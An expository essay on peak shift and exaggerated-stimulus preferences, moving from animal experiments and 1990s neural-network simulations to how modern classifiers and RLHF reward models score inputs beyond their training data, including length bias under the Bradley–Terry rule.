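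The steps in this calculation never quite reach zero, but they soon become too small to matter much. Real evolution would probably stop well before the bees' preference did, because the slight advantage of a brighter pigment could be outweighed by the resources needed to make it and the risk that a colour that stands out to bees also stands out to animals that eat flowers.

Peak shift can also explain why males and females of some species differ only moderately. If animals have to tell the sexes apart, peak shift at first favours more distinctive males and females. Once animals rarely confuse the two, greater differences bring little further benefit.

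The exaggeration could last longer if the mimic followed. Each time the rewarding flower came to look less like the mimic, the mimics that still resembled it would get more visits. The mimic (the S−) would then catch up, the two would become hard to tell apart again, and the peak shift would increase again. An open-ended gradient would not weaken in this way either. If a bird's response keeps rising with the size of an ornament, something else must limit that size, such as the difficulty of flying with a long tail. The largest ornaments in nature therefore fit open-ended preferences better than the kind of peak shift that Hanson found.

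All this describes how signals could evolve. The experiments with bees and finches support the first step, a learned preference for exaggerated signals, but they didn't follow any population of signallers over generations. The flowers were artificial and the finches' beaks were painted, so neither signal could be inherited.

### The rat and the rectangle

Many people know peak shift from a story that the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein told in *The Science of Art* (1999). A rat gets a reward for choosing a rectangle with a 3:2 aspect ratio, but not a square. It then responds even more to a longer, thinner rectangle with a ratio of 4:1. Ramachandran and Hirstein say the rat has learned a rule, "rectangularity", and suggest that artists appeal to us in the same way, by exaggerating whatever makes their subject distinctive. A caricaturist, for example,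 exaggerates the ways a politician's face differs from the average.

In his commentary *Peak shift, prototypicality and aesthetic preference*, Colin Martindale objects that peak shift requires S+ and S− to be very similar. If an animal learns to respond to a tone of 1,000 hertz, an S− of 950 hertz can shift the peak, but an S− of 500 hertz is too different. He also distinguishes peak shift from behavioural contrast, which could make the rat respond more without making it favour a longer rectangle.

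Martindale's condition is a little too strict as a general rule. In *Generalization of color by chickens*, Baddeley, Osorio and Jones found that chicks that had learned a fine discrimination between colours showed a smaller peak shift than chicks that had learned a coarse one, the reverse of Hanson's result. Still, a square may be too different from a 3-to-2 rectangle to cause a peak shift in rats.

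The distance to the new rectangle is a bigger problem. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the ratio is an equal step, the 4-to-1 rectangle is 2.4 times as far from the training rectangle as the square is, in the opposite direction. On an ordinary scale it is five times as far. Hanson's pigeons pecked much less at only twice the distance. If rats treated rectangles as pigeons treat colours, they should respond less to the 4-to-1 rectangle than to a slightly elongated one, and perhaps less than to the original.

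Ramachandran and Hirstein's account could still be true if elongation gave an open-ended gradient, or if rats could follow a rule as people do. Because the account appeals to a rule, it is closer to the experiments on people than to those on pigeons.

It is also unclear what the S− would be in art. For a caricature, the average face is a reasonable candidate, since it resembles the subject's face and viewers need to tell the two apart. But viewers have not been punished for responding to average faces, and they can recognize a caricature easily without finding it beautiful. A statue or an abstract painting often has no obvious S−.

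Popular accounts don't always attribute supernormal responses to peak shift. Scientific American's *Extreme Function* presents peak shift as a possible force in evolution, but lists a "gull chick principle" separately. Herring gull chicks peck at the red patch on a parent's bill to get food, and they peck faster at a thin red rod with three white bands near its tip. The rod looks very little like a gull's head, and no one has identified an S− that would shift the chicks' preference from the head toward the rod.

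## Simulations with small neural networks

Simulating an animal lets researchers choose every stimulus that shapes its responses, whereas they could not even list all of those stimuli for a wild gull. In the 1990s several biologists began using small neural networks to simulate animals. Such a network has an input layer that registers the stimulus, an output cell that gives the response, and usually a "hidden" layer in between. Each cell multiplies the signals it receives by the weights of their connections, adds the results, and passes the total through an S-shaped function that keeps the cell's output between 0 and 1.

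### A simulated female bird

The best-known of these simulations is by Enquist and Arak (1993), in *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*. Kamo (2000) describes its design in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*. A six-by-six grid of light receptors represented a female bird's retina. The receptors fed ten hidden cells, which fed one output cell, for 370 connections in all. The males were crude figures made of filled squares. The network had to accept males of the right species (S+), which had tails two squares long, and reject males of the wrong species (S−), which had tails one square long. It also had to reject random patterns of squares.

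Enquist and Arak set the weights with a genetic algorithm, a procedure that imitates natural selection. It copies the networks that recognize males best, makes small random changes to some of the copies' weights, and repeats the cycle. After many generations the networks could tell the two kinds of male apart. They also responded more strongly to males with tails longer than S+'s than to S+ itself, although selection had never favoured a preference for such males.

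Enquist and Arak concluded that recognition systems have "inevitable biases in response", and that these might be enough to explain why males of many species evolved exaggerated features. This is a bold claim because most theories of such features require the female to gain something from her preference, such as healthier or more attractive sons. If the bias is inevitable, her preference requires only that she recognize her own species.

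### A failed repetition

Kamo, Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa rebuilt the network and got a different result. They ran populations of 20 networks for 10,000 generations. In each generation they showed every network 50 right males, 50 wrong males and 50 random patterns from a fixed set of 20. A network gained a point for accepting a right male and lost one for accepting anything else. Only the ten best networks then left copies, two each. The males appeared in many positions and orientations, so a network could not succeed by responding to a single square.

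The final networks accepted 98.1% of the right males and 2.6% of the wrong ones. They generalized to males with a tail of three squares, accepting them often, but less often than the right males. When the researchers made tails of intermediate length by colouring the last square grey, acceptance still peaked at exactly two squares, so the networks showed no peak shift.

The networks accepted S+ 98.1% of the time, so a stronger response could have raised acceptance by less than two percentage points. That ceiling might hide a small preference for longer tails, but it can't explain why the networks accepted longer tails less often than S+.

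When the researchers used new random patterns in every generation, the networks learned poorly and still accepted about 20% of the wrong males at the end. When each random pattern had only two filled squares, the networks accepted a male with lengthened wings about as often as the right male, probably because they could reject many patterns just for having few filled squares. The random patterns act as S− stimuli on many sides of S+, which should work against a shift. But S+ still drew the strongest response when the researchers left out the random patterns and the short-tailed male was the only S−.

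Kamo's thesis calls Enquist and Arak's result "completely wrong", which is harsher than the evidence supports. He acknowledges that they described their procedure too briefly for anyone to copy it exactly. He suspects that they trained their networks too little, but in his own simulation the response to the three-square tail stayed below the response to S+ throughout training, so stopping early would not have produced their result. Even if their networks were only half trained, the bias might still be relevant to animals, since the peak shift in Terrace's pigeons also faded with long training. The failed repetition is still strong evidence against calling the bias "inevitable", because Kamo's networks recognized the right male almost perfectly without preferring an exaggerated one.

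### Whether the networks resemble animals

In 1995 the zoologists Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford had already raised a more general objection. They argued that networks with so few cells and connections may differ from real recognition systems in important ways, and so can't establish general principles of perception. They also doubted that the networks' response to exaggerated signals closely resembled peak shift or supernormal responses. In related simulations, networks had come to prefer symmetrical patterns, and Dawkins and Guilford suspected this was an artefact of how the modellers had set them up. They did think more sophisticated networks captured known properties of real visual systems.

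The doubt about peak shift was reasonable, because the simulation's procedure was very different from Hanson's experiment. The network's preference for long tails evolved over thousands of generations of selection, and the stimuli it had to reject included random patterns.

In *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998) gave multilayer networks the same tasks as the animals in published experiments. They then tested the networks on new stimuli, as the experimenters had tested the animals. They report that the networks reproduced the animals' results on generalization, peak shift and stimulus intensity.

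This largely answers the complaint that the networks' responses are no parallel to peak shift, at least for learned responses, because networks given an animal's training produce gradients like the animal's, including the displaced peak. It does less to answer the complaint that simple networks may work differently from brains. The experimental results were already known, and more than one kind of model can reproduce them. The overlap model, which has no hidden cells and does not learn, also gives a shifted peak for hue and a rising gradient for intensity. A network's success with the same data therefore shows that its mechanism is sufficient, but not that animals use it. Success on learned tasks also does not settle Enquist and Arak's claim that natural selection would produce the same biases.

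A network's small size may be less of a problem than Dawkins and Guilford thought. In *Modeling phonotaxis in female Gryllus bimaculatus with artificial neural networks*, Meckenhäuser, Hennig and Nawrot (2011) used networks with only three hidden cells to predict how attractive female crickets find different courtship songs. The predictions tracked the females' behaviour, though this doesn't show that the networks work like a cricket's brain.

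### Frogs with a simulated ancestry

A harder test is to train a network on what an animal has to recognize and then check whether it predicts the animal's response to stimuli new to both. Steven Phelps and Michael Ryan did this with túngara frogs, whose females find mates by approaching the males' calls. In *Neural networks predict response biases of female túngara frogs* (1998), they found that networks could predict how far the females generalize to unfamiliar calls.

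A female túngara frog inherits a nervous system that earlier species used to recognize other calls. In *History influences signal recognition*, Phelps and Ryan (2000) gave groups of neural networks different evolutionary histories, then selected them all to recognize the túngara call. Every group became equally good at it, but the groups responded differently to novel calls. The closer a network's history was to the one biologists have proposed for the real frog, the better the network predicted the responses of real females.

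So two learners can be equally accurate on their present task and still respond differently to new stimuli because of what they learned before. Theories that predict a response from S+ and S− alone have difficulty explaining this. The result also provides some support for the networks that a match to old data would not, because networks trained with the realistic history did better than those trained with other histories and the same target call.

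Phelps, Ryan and Rand (2001), in *Vestigial preference functions in neural networks and túngara frogs*, combined the simulations with behavioural experiments on live females. Vestigial preferences are left over from an earlier stage of evolution. They pull the response towards a call that used to be the right one, whereas peak shift moves it away from an S−. The two would look the same if the ancestor's call lay on the far side of S+ from the S−. The frogs' history is also inferred, since nobody can record the call of an extinct species.

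### How the input code decides the result

The networks' input helps explain the disagreement over the simulated birds. Each receptor registered only whether its own square was filled, and no cell in the network registered length. The magazine Down To Earth, in *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*, nevertheless described the input as a male bird "with a certain tail length".

If, for simplicity, the male always appears in the same place, the two training images differ only in the second square of the tail. The third tail square is empty in both, so the network learns nothing about it from telling the two males apart. In the overlap model, a tail of three squares gets the same score as a tail of two. If a single receptor had registered length instead, with activity of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for tails of one, two and three squares, the scores would have been 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, and the longest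 tail would have scored highest.

The outcome of the actual simulations is harder to work out by hand, because they moved the males around and every square was sometimes part of a male. But the example shows that a longer tail need not give a network whose inputs are squares more of anything it has learned to respond to. Whether the network responds more strongly to a longer tail may depend on details such as where the males appear and which other squares the random patterns fill.

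The same point applies to loudness. A hypothetical learner with no hidden cells starts with all its weights at zero and trains on two sounds, a quieter S− and a louder S+, until it responds 0 to S− and 1 to S+. The table shows its response to louder sounds under three input codes.

| What the inputs register | S− | S+ | One step louder | Two steps louder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptor activity, which grows with loudness | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
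| Overlapping bands of loudness | 0 | 1 | 1.31 | 0.84 |
| A separate label for each loudness | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, one input equals the receptors' activity (0.4 for S−, 0.6 for S+, then 0.8 and 1.0), and another is always on. The only weights that fit the training give a response of five times the activity minus two, so the response keeps rising beyond S+. If S+ and S− are swapped, the response rises towards quieter sounds, as it did in the rats trained with 78 and 87 decibels. In the second row, each input responds most to one loudness and less to neighbouring ones, with an overlap of 0.80 between sounds one step apart. The response then peaks beyond S+ and declines, as pigeons' responses to hue do.

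A network that receives each sound as a separate label does not generalize to new sounds. A new sound activates an input that was inactive throughout training, and an error-correcting rule changes a weight only when its input is active. Hidden cells don't solve this, because the new label's connections would still have their random starting weights, making the response arbitrary.

In Ghirlanda's comparison, too, models could not reproduce the animal data on intensity if their inputs were too remote from the sense organs. The 1998 networks therefore probably succeeded on intensity at least as much because of their inputs as because of their hidden layers.

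Kamo later worked with Ghirlanda and Enquist on a simulation where brightness was the input, and this time the networks did favour exaggeration. Each network had ten receptors. S− was completely black, and S+ was very dark and could evolve. In one version, a new network in each generation learned the two signals by back-propagation, a method that traces the error at the output back through the layers and corrects each weight. A slightly altered S+ then competed with the original, and the one that drew the better response survived.

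When brightness carried no penalty, S+ evolved to be as bright as possible. When the penalty grew with the square of the brightness, so that doubling the brightness quadrupled the penalty, S+ settled at an intermediate level. With enough training in each generation, that level was higher than in a version where the networks inherited their weights. Training the networks even more made S+ dimmer, but it remained brighter than in the version with inherited weights.

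The researchers give two reasons for the exaggeration. A trained network responded more strongly to signals somewhat brighter than the one it had learned, which they call peak shift, and bright signals were much quicker to learn. In the simple error-correcting rule, a signal that drives the receptors to 0.1 changes each weight by a tenth as much as one that drives them to 1.0, and each changed weight then adds a tenth as much to the response. One round of training with the dimmer signal therefore changes the response to it by about a hundredth as much. Some of the exaggeration thus came from signals being easier to learn rather than from a preference for unfamiliar stimuli. Because S+ and S− differed in brightness, the stronger response to brighter signals looks more like the rats' responses to noise than like Hanson's result with hue.

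The structure of the inputs can also create preferences unrelated to exaggeration. In another simulation, Kamo and Iwasa used 37 inputs, each tuned to a different musical pitch. They trained networks to accept single tones accompanied by their harmonics, the higher tones that sound along with almost any natural note, and to reject noise. They then played pairs of pure tones. Of 50 networks, 46 responded more to consonant pairs, such as C and G, than to dissonant ones, presumably because the gaps between harmonics are consonant intervals. When they instead trained networks to discriminate directly between intervals, with one consonant interval as S+ and a dissonant interval a semitone narrower as S−, only 55 of 100 networks preferred other consonant intervals, about what chance would give.

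A bias can even arise before any learning, without an S−. *A small, computationally flexible network produces the phenotypic diversity of song recognition*, a study of crickets, traces one to their nerve cells' declining response to a long tone. This decline probably evolved to save energy or to make recognition reliable at different volumes. As a side effect, it favours songs in which the pulses of sound are short relative to the pauses, and so favours less sound rather than more. *Endless forms of sexual selection*, a review of mate choice, distinguishes biases caused by discrimination learning from those that come directly from the senses or from later processing in the brain.

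## How trained classifiers score inputs beyond their data

The small networks of the 1990s sometimes favoured exaggerated stimuli, depending largely on what their inputs represented. Modern classifiers are much bigger, but logistic regression, the simplest kind, shows most clearly how a score can keep rising outside the training data.

With two classes, logistic regression needs only one logit. Suppose each input is a single measurement, x. The S− examples form a bell curve centered on −1 and the S+ examples form one centered on +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Given plenty of examples of each, training produces a logit of about 2x. The boundary between the classes is at x = 0, and doubling an input's distance from the boundary doubles its logit.

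| x | 1 (centre of S+) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Probability of S+ | 88% | 98% | 99.97% | 99.99999% |
| S+ examples at least this far out | 50% | 16% | 0.1% | about one in a trillion |

All four inputs get the same label, but a program that ranks them by score will put x = 8 first, although the training data almost certainly contained nothing like it. The logit and the probability rank inputs in the same order, but adding another term to the score can make their rankings differ. Suppose the program subtracts 0.05 from the score for every unit of x. If the score is the probability, the best input is at about x = 1.8. If it is the logit, there is no best input, because every further unit of x adds 2 and subtracts only 0.05.

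The size of a logit means little by itself. If the two clusters don't overlap, the weights keep growing as long as training continues, so a logit of 16 may only reflect a long training run. It is more useful to compare a new input's logit with the logit for S+ in the same classifier.

### Straight lines beyond the data

The networks of the 1990s passed each hidden unit's total through an S-shaped activation function. Deep networks now often use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) instead, which outputs zero for a negative total and leaves a positive total unchanged. A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region the same units are active, so every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A straight line that leaves a region never returns to it, so an input that moves far enough along any straight line enters a last region, where each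 logit changes at a constant rate.

That argument leaves open how soon the last region begins. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that the slope of a two-layer ReLU network's output approaches a constant along any line from the origin (the input whose measurements are all zero). The difference between the slope and that constant shrinks at least as fast as one over the distance from the origin. The proof applies to an infinitely wide network trained with a squared-error loss and infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the outputs became straight almost as soon as the training data ended, and a straight line always accounted for more than 99% of their variation there.

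These networks predicted quantities rather than classes, and some of those quantities followed curves such as parabolas, which a straight line can't continue correctly. For a classifier, the result rules out a peak in the outermost region, but the logit for S+ could still rise or fall forever beyond S+.

Far enough in any one direction, an input to a ReLU network stays in a single region, where each class's logit changes at a constant rate. The logit with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others by any margin. With two classes, if one logit gains 0.3 on the other per unit of distance, about 23 units are enough to raise its class's probability from 50% to 99.9%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that in almost every direction the probability of some class approaches 100%, provided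 no two classes have exactly the same weights in a region.

To test this on image classifiers, Hein and colleagues started with images of random noise and multiplied every pixel by an increasing factor until the network was 99.9% confident of some class. They repeated the test on networks they had also trained to be unsure about noise.

| Training images | Median multiplier, normal training | Median multiplier, extra training on noise |
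|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 9.9 | 9.9 |

After the extra training, pictures in three of the four cases had to be multiplied by a larger factor before the networks became highly confident, and by an enormously larger one for digits, but the high confidence still appeared. Most of the multiplied pictures were no longer valid images because some pixels exceeded the maximum brightness. When the researchers cut the values back to the permitted range, the normally trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the pictures.

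This is good evidence that logits grow with the size of an input, but poor evidence for anything like peak shift, because noise belongs to no class and the winning class is just the one whose logit rises fastest in that direction. A closer parallel would start from a real S+ example and exaggerate the features that distinguish it from S−.

In the same experiments, however, all four normally trained networks were less confident, on average, about every set of unfamiliar images than about new images of the kind they had learned. The exceptions were images that Hein and colleagues had adjusted, pixel by pixel, to raise the network's confidence. The digit network's average confidence was 99.1% on new digits, 82.1% on letters, 65.4% on pictures of clothing and 46.3% on unscaled noise.

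### The choice of activation function

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, often replace ReLU with a smoother function called GELU, which multiplies a unit's total by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that total. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and fades to zero in the other, so one might expect a whole network to grow in only one direction.

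Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, found that a trained network's output usually keeps growing in both directions beyond its training data. They trained a network with 64 hidden GELU units to output x² for x between −3 and 3. Its output was about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, far below the correct 40,000 but still rising steadily on both sides. The 34 units with positive input weights grew in output as x increased, and the 30 with negative weights did so as x decreased. In a wider check of 15 trained networks, the output grew on both sides in 14. In the other network, every input weight was positive, and the output levelled off on the left.

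Networks built from units with a maximum output behave differently. The sigmoid, the S-shaped function used in the 1990s networks, levels off at both ends, and so does tanh. Once every unit is at one of its limits, the network's output can't change. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2022) cites earlier work in which the outputs of ReLU networks went toward infinity and those of tanh networks settled at a constant.

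The constant can still be well above any value in the training data. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on the same parabola, whose largest value in the training range was 9. The network's output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Someone who tested it only slightly beyond the training range would have seen the output rising with no sign of a limit.

A radial-basis unit responds most to one input and less to inputs farther from it, much like the elements in Blough's model of the pigeon. Hein and colleagues prove that a classifier made of such units gives every class nearly the same probability far from its training data. Its confidence therefore fades with distance, as pigeons' responses to hue do, while ReLU and GELU networks are more like the rats trained with noise.

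The activation function alone doesn't determine what a network outputs far from its training data. Hsieh (2020), in *Improving predictions by nonlinear regression models from outlying input data*, fitted sets of 100 small networks to noisy points from a gentle curve. The networks in each set differed only in their random starting weights, yet their outputs diverged widely outside the range of the data, despite agreeing closely within it. A finding about extreme inputs in one network may therefore not hold in another.

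### Drifting towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that in most of their experiments, outputs moved towards a constant, rather than becoming more extreme, as inputs got further from the training data. This constant was close to the output that would have done best in training if the network could not use its input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that output is a probability of 10% for each class.

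Kang and colleagues trained and tested networks on eight datasets. They trained some on photographs and tested them on sketches and artistic renditions, or on the same kind of photograph with added corruption. They trained others on product pictures of household objects and tested them on clip art, or trained them on skin lesions from one country's patients and tested them on lesions from another's. Other tests used blurred faces, unfamiliar subtypes of animals and objects, and product reviews by new customers. They used two common types of convolutional network for the images and a small transformer for the reviews.

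To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell it from the training set. A score of 0.5 meant the two sets were indistinguishable, and a score of 1 meant the classifier could always tell them apart. With few exceptions, the higher the score, the closer the network's outputs were to the constant. This held for three loss functions.

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the hidden layers. Training tunes each layer's weights to the few patterns of activity that familiar inputs produce. An unfamiliar input produces patterns that fit those weights less well, so its signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the fixed values that each layer adds whatever the input. The researchers calculated the output from the biases alone and found that it was close to the best constant.

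Some of the networks predicted both a value and a margin of uncertainty, and the predicted uncertainty grew for unfamiliar images. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs just make all outputs smaller.

In another experiment, the network had to predict the payoff from each possible answer. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining to answer earned nothing. With ten classes, a random label earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average. As the researchers added noise to pictures of cars, making the inputs less familiar, the predicted payoffs drifted towards −3.5 for every label and 0 for declining. The highest predicted payoff therefore fell, and a program that chose the answer with the highest prediction declined more and more often.

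The results for images are consistent enough that anyone who claims trained networks favour the unfamiliar has to account for them. The result for text is weaker because it comes from one dataset and one transformer. To make the change larger, the researchers also kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to give less confident outputs when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the average output towards the constant.

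Later work has found the same weakening of the signal. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) describes classifiers that, even after standard training, place unfamiliar images nearer the origin of the last hidden layer than familiar ones. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) derives an extreme version for networks trained so long that all examples of a class converge on one point in that layer. If training also includes a penalty on large weights, inputs from classes outside the training set end up at the origin itself, where the network gives every class the same probability. In both papers, the unfamiliar inputs belong to none of the trained classes. An exaggerated S+ differs because it has more of the feature the network learned to detect.

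Two exceptions that Kang and colleagues report are more like that case. In one, the researchers altered digits by following the network's own gradients, a standard way to fool a classifier. The altered digits were less familiar than the originals, but they produced stronger signals in the hidden layers and outputs further from the constant. In the other, a network estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant, as expected, but adding speckled noise raised them, and more noise raised them further. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise exaggerated a feature that the network relied on, and the network responded as if to a very old face.

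### Exaggeration and corruption

These findings are compatible because unfamiliar inputs can differ from the training data in different ways. For example, a linear score with weights of 2 and 0 on two measurements gives an S+ at (1, 0) a score of 2. The inputs (2, 0) and (0.5, 0.87) are about equally far from S+, but (2, 0) scores 4 because it has twice as much of the feature that matters, while (0.5, 0.87) scores 1 because it has half as much of that feature and its increase in the other has no effect.

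Most ways of degrading an image resemble the second input. The small colour photographs used in these experiments are 32 pixels on each side, so each consists of 3,072 numbers. With that many numbers, a change in a random direction typically alters a linear score only about 1/55 as much as an equally large change along the weights. Rotation, blur and a new artistic style aren't random changes, but nobody chose them to exaggerate the differences between classes.

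Kang and colleagues' proof is also compatible with rising scores. It concerns ReLU networks without biases and assumes inputs no longer than a fixed limit. In such a network, doubling every value in an input exactly doubles the output, even if the network responds weakly to corrupted pictures.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the findings differently, by limiting their claim about growth to networks that predict quantities, have no normalization layers and put no bound on the output. They point out that probabilities can't exceed 1, and that when inputs have many measurements, a network's output tends to depend on little more than its biases. Both points are true of Kang's experiments, but neither covers a program that ranks inputs by logit, since logits have no such maximum. A large number of measurements isn't enough to prevent growth either, because Hein and colleagues got rising confidence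 from images with thousands of pixel values. The direction of the change explains more of the evidence than the number of measurements does.

### What normalization limits

Layer normalization, which is standard in transformers, subtracts the average from a layer's activities and divides the result by their standard deviation. Activities of 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do activities of 2, 4 and 6. Increasing all the activities by the same factor therefore changes nothing in the layers that follow.

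Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that a single layer norm anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully trained network keeps the network's average output within a fixed bound, however distant the input. Without layer norm, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. They also trained ordinary networks, with two hidden layers of 128 units, on a wave, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the range of the data, the networks without layer norm continued the trend they had at its edge, while those with it soon levelled off.

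The bound in the proof rises with the number of training examples, so for a large dataset it could be far above any score seen in training. The bound also depends on how the network was trained. Ziomek and colleagues show that some networks with layer normalization fit their training data as well as possible but have no limit on their outputs for other inputs.

Normalization also allows a large peak shift. With three activities, it places every pattern on a circle. Suppose S+ and S− are 30 degrees apart on that circle, and a final layer learns the boundary that is as far as possible from both. The layer's logit peaks 75 degrees beyond S+, on the side away from S−, at 3.9 times the logit for S+, and then declines. Normalization has given the gradient a peak instead of letting it rise indefinitely, but the peak is two and a half times as far from S+ as S− is. In Hanson's pigeons, the two distances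 were about equal. A real network has many more activities and further layers, so these numbers only illustrate what normalization allows.

Normalization doesn't seem to cause the drift that Kang and colleagues found. They compared networks with layer normalization, with batch normalization, and with no normalization, and the signals from unfamiliar inputs weakened similarly in all of them.

### Graded tests on modern networks

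None of these experiments trained a network on one S+ and one nearby S− and then moved the stimulus step by step past S+. No published study appears to do this with a modern image classifier, although some come fairly close.

*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (2018) tested a face-recognition network on faces ranging from weakened versions ("anti-caricatures") to full caricatures. The network was better at telling people apart when their faces were caricatured, because it treated different people's faces as less alike. A caricature remained about as similar to other pictures of the same person as an ordinary picture was. Because the study measured similarity between pairs of pictures, it can't show whether the network would score a caricature of someone above a true likeness.

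*Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization* (2022) measured how an image network's generalization changed with an image's distance from the centre of its category. The results followed two lines, one sloping down with distance and the other sloping up. Distance from the centre doesn't indicate direction, so this measure doesn't distinguish an image that lies towards a rival category from one that lies away from it. The rising line does show that responses need not fall as images become less typical.

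The gradient may be fairly flat beyond S+. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) argue in *Category learning in deep neural networks* that learning to classify stretches a network's internal representation near the boundary between categories and compresses it further away. They confirm this in networks trained on handwritten digits. If the compression continues past the training examples, a step beyond S+ would change the network's activity less than a step of the same size between S− and S+. However, their theory describes networks adapted to the data they receive, so it makes no firm prediction about inputs outside the range of that data.

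A direct version of Hanson's experiment would take little compute. The researcher would train a network to accept pictures of a green disc (S+) and reject pictures of a slightly yellower one (S−), varying the disc's size and position. A control network would learn to accept the same green disc and reject blank pictures. With the weights fixed, both networks would then score discs across a wide range of hues, extending past S+, on the side away from S−, by at least five times the distance between the two. If the first network's scores peaked beyond S+ on that side and the control's did not, that would be a peak shift. The researcher should record logits as well as probabilities, because the probabilities may be too close to 1 to show a difference. The researcher should also repeat the training from perhaps 20 random starts and plot each network separately, since averages across networks can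 mislead, as averages across people can.

Digital images would complicate a test of hue because they store colour as amounts of red, green and blue. Changing a yellowish green to a pure green mostly removes red, so hue might behave like an intensity dimension until no red was left. Repeating the test with brightness would help separate the effect of the training from the effect of this way of storing colour.

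The experiment in which chickens learned to tell an average male face from an average female one could be adapted to test how a network scores caricatures. The network would learn the same discrimination, then score faces that go past S+ in small steps. It would also score comparison faces, made by changing the S+ face just as much in ways that don't distinguish the sexes. If the logit rose for the exaggerated faces and fell for the comparison faces, the network would be extrapolating along the dimension it had learned while responding to other unfamiliar changes as Kang and colleagues describe. If the logit fell for both, the effect of unfamiliarity would outweigh that of exaggeration, at least for faces. Pictures generated by maximizing one unit's activity can't replace this test, because that procedure searches through all the pixels at once instead of following a single dimension.

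## How reward models score answers beyond their data

A reward model, unlike a classifier, gives each input just one score. Developers use this score as a stand-in for human judgement, although Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as at best correlated with a chatbot's performance. The weights stay fixed once training ends. A researcher can then show the model any answer and record the score, much as Hanson showed his pigeons new lights.

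### The Bradley–Terry rule

The formula given earlier for reward models is the Bradley–Terry rule, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. In shorter notation, with r for the score, it is

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training fits the scores to people's choices by reducing a loss. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, write the loss for each pair as −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where r is an answer's score and σ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner is two points ahead and 2.13 when it is two points behind. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore change its weights the most.

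People often disagree about which answer is better. If they prefer answer A to answer B in 60% of comparisons, the reward model's average loss is lowest when A's score is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 points higher than B's. If they always prefer A, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows.

### Longer answers, and answers that are too long

Suppose the answers in a training set run from 100 to 400 words. The two answers in each pair differ by 100 words, and the longer one wins 60% of the time. If the score rises linearly with length, it gains 0.405 points per 100 words. A 400-word answer then scores 1.22 points more than a 100-word one, so the model predicts that the longer answer wins 77% of the time.

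Each extra 100 words adds 0.405 points to an answer's score, a mild preference that multiplies its odds of winning by 1.5. A 2,000-word answer is 1,600 words longer than a 400-word one, so it scores 16 × 0.405 ≈ 6.49 points more. Its predicted odds of winning are about 657 to 1, a probability of 0.998, though no pair in the training set contained an answer of that length.

The training data don't require this prediction. A score that rises up to 400 words and then stays level fits every pair just as well, but gives the 2,000-word answer an even chance. The near-certainty comes from extending the straight line beyond the data, as deep networks often do.

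The prediction changes if some answers lost for being too long. Suppose a second training set has only two kinds of pair, in equal numbers. In one, a 300-word answer is compared with a 400-word answer, and the longer one wins 60% of the time. In the other, a 700-word answer is compared with an 800-word answer, and the shorter one wins 60% of the time.

| Training set | Shape of the score | Chance that 2,000 words beat 400 |
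|---|---|---|
| First | Straight line | 99.8% |
| First | Rises to 400 words, then level | 50% |
| Second | Straight line | 50% |
| Second | Rises to 550 words, then falls equally fast | 0.5% |
| Second | Parabola | less than one in a billion |

With the second set, none of the three scores favours the 2,000-word answer. They still differ in how poorly they rate it, because 2,000 words is as far outside the data as before. The parabola gives the long answer a higher probability of losing than the first straight line gave it of winning, but the data support this prediction no better.

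If the score is linear in length, a few pairs in which an overly long answer loses may not be enough to stop it from favoring very long answers. Suppose the two answers in every pair again differ by 100 words. In nine tenths of the pairs, the longer answer wins 60% of the time. In the remaining tenth, both answers are over 400 words and the longer one always loses. The longer answer then wins 54% of the time overall, and a linear score fitted to all the pairs still predicts that a 2,000-word answer beats a 400-word one about 93% of the time. A network that can fit a nonlinear score could learn where the preference reverses.

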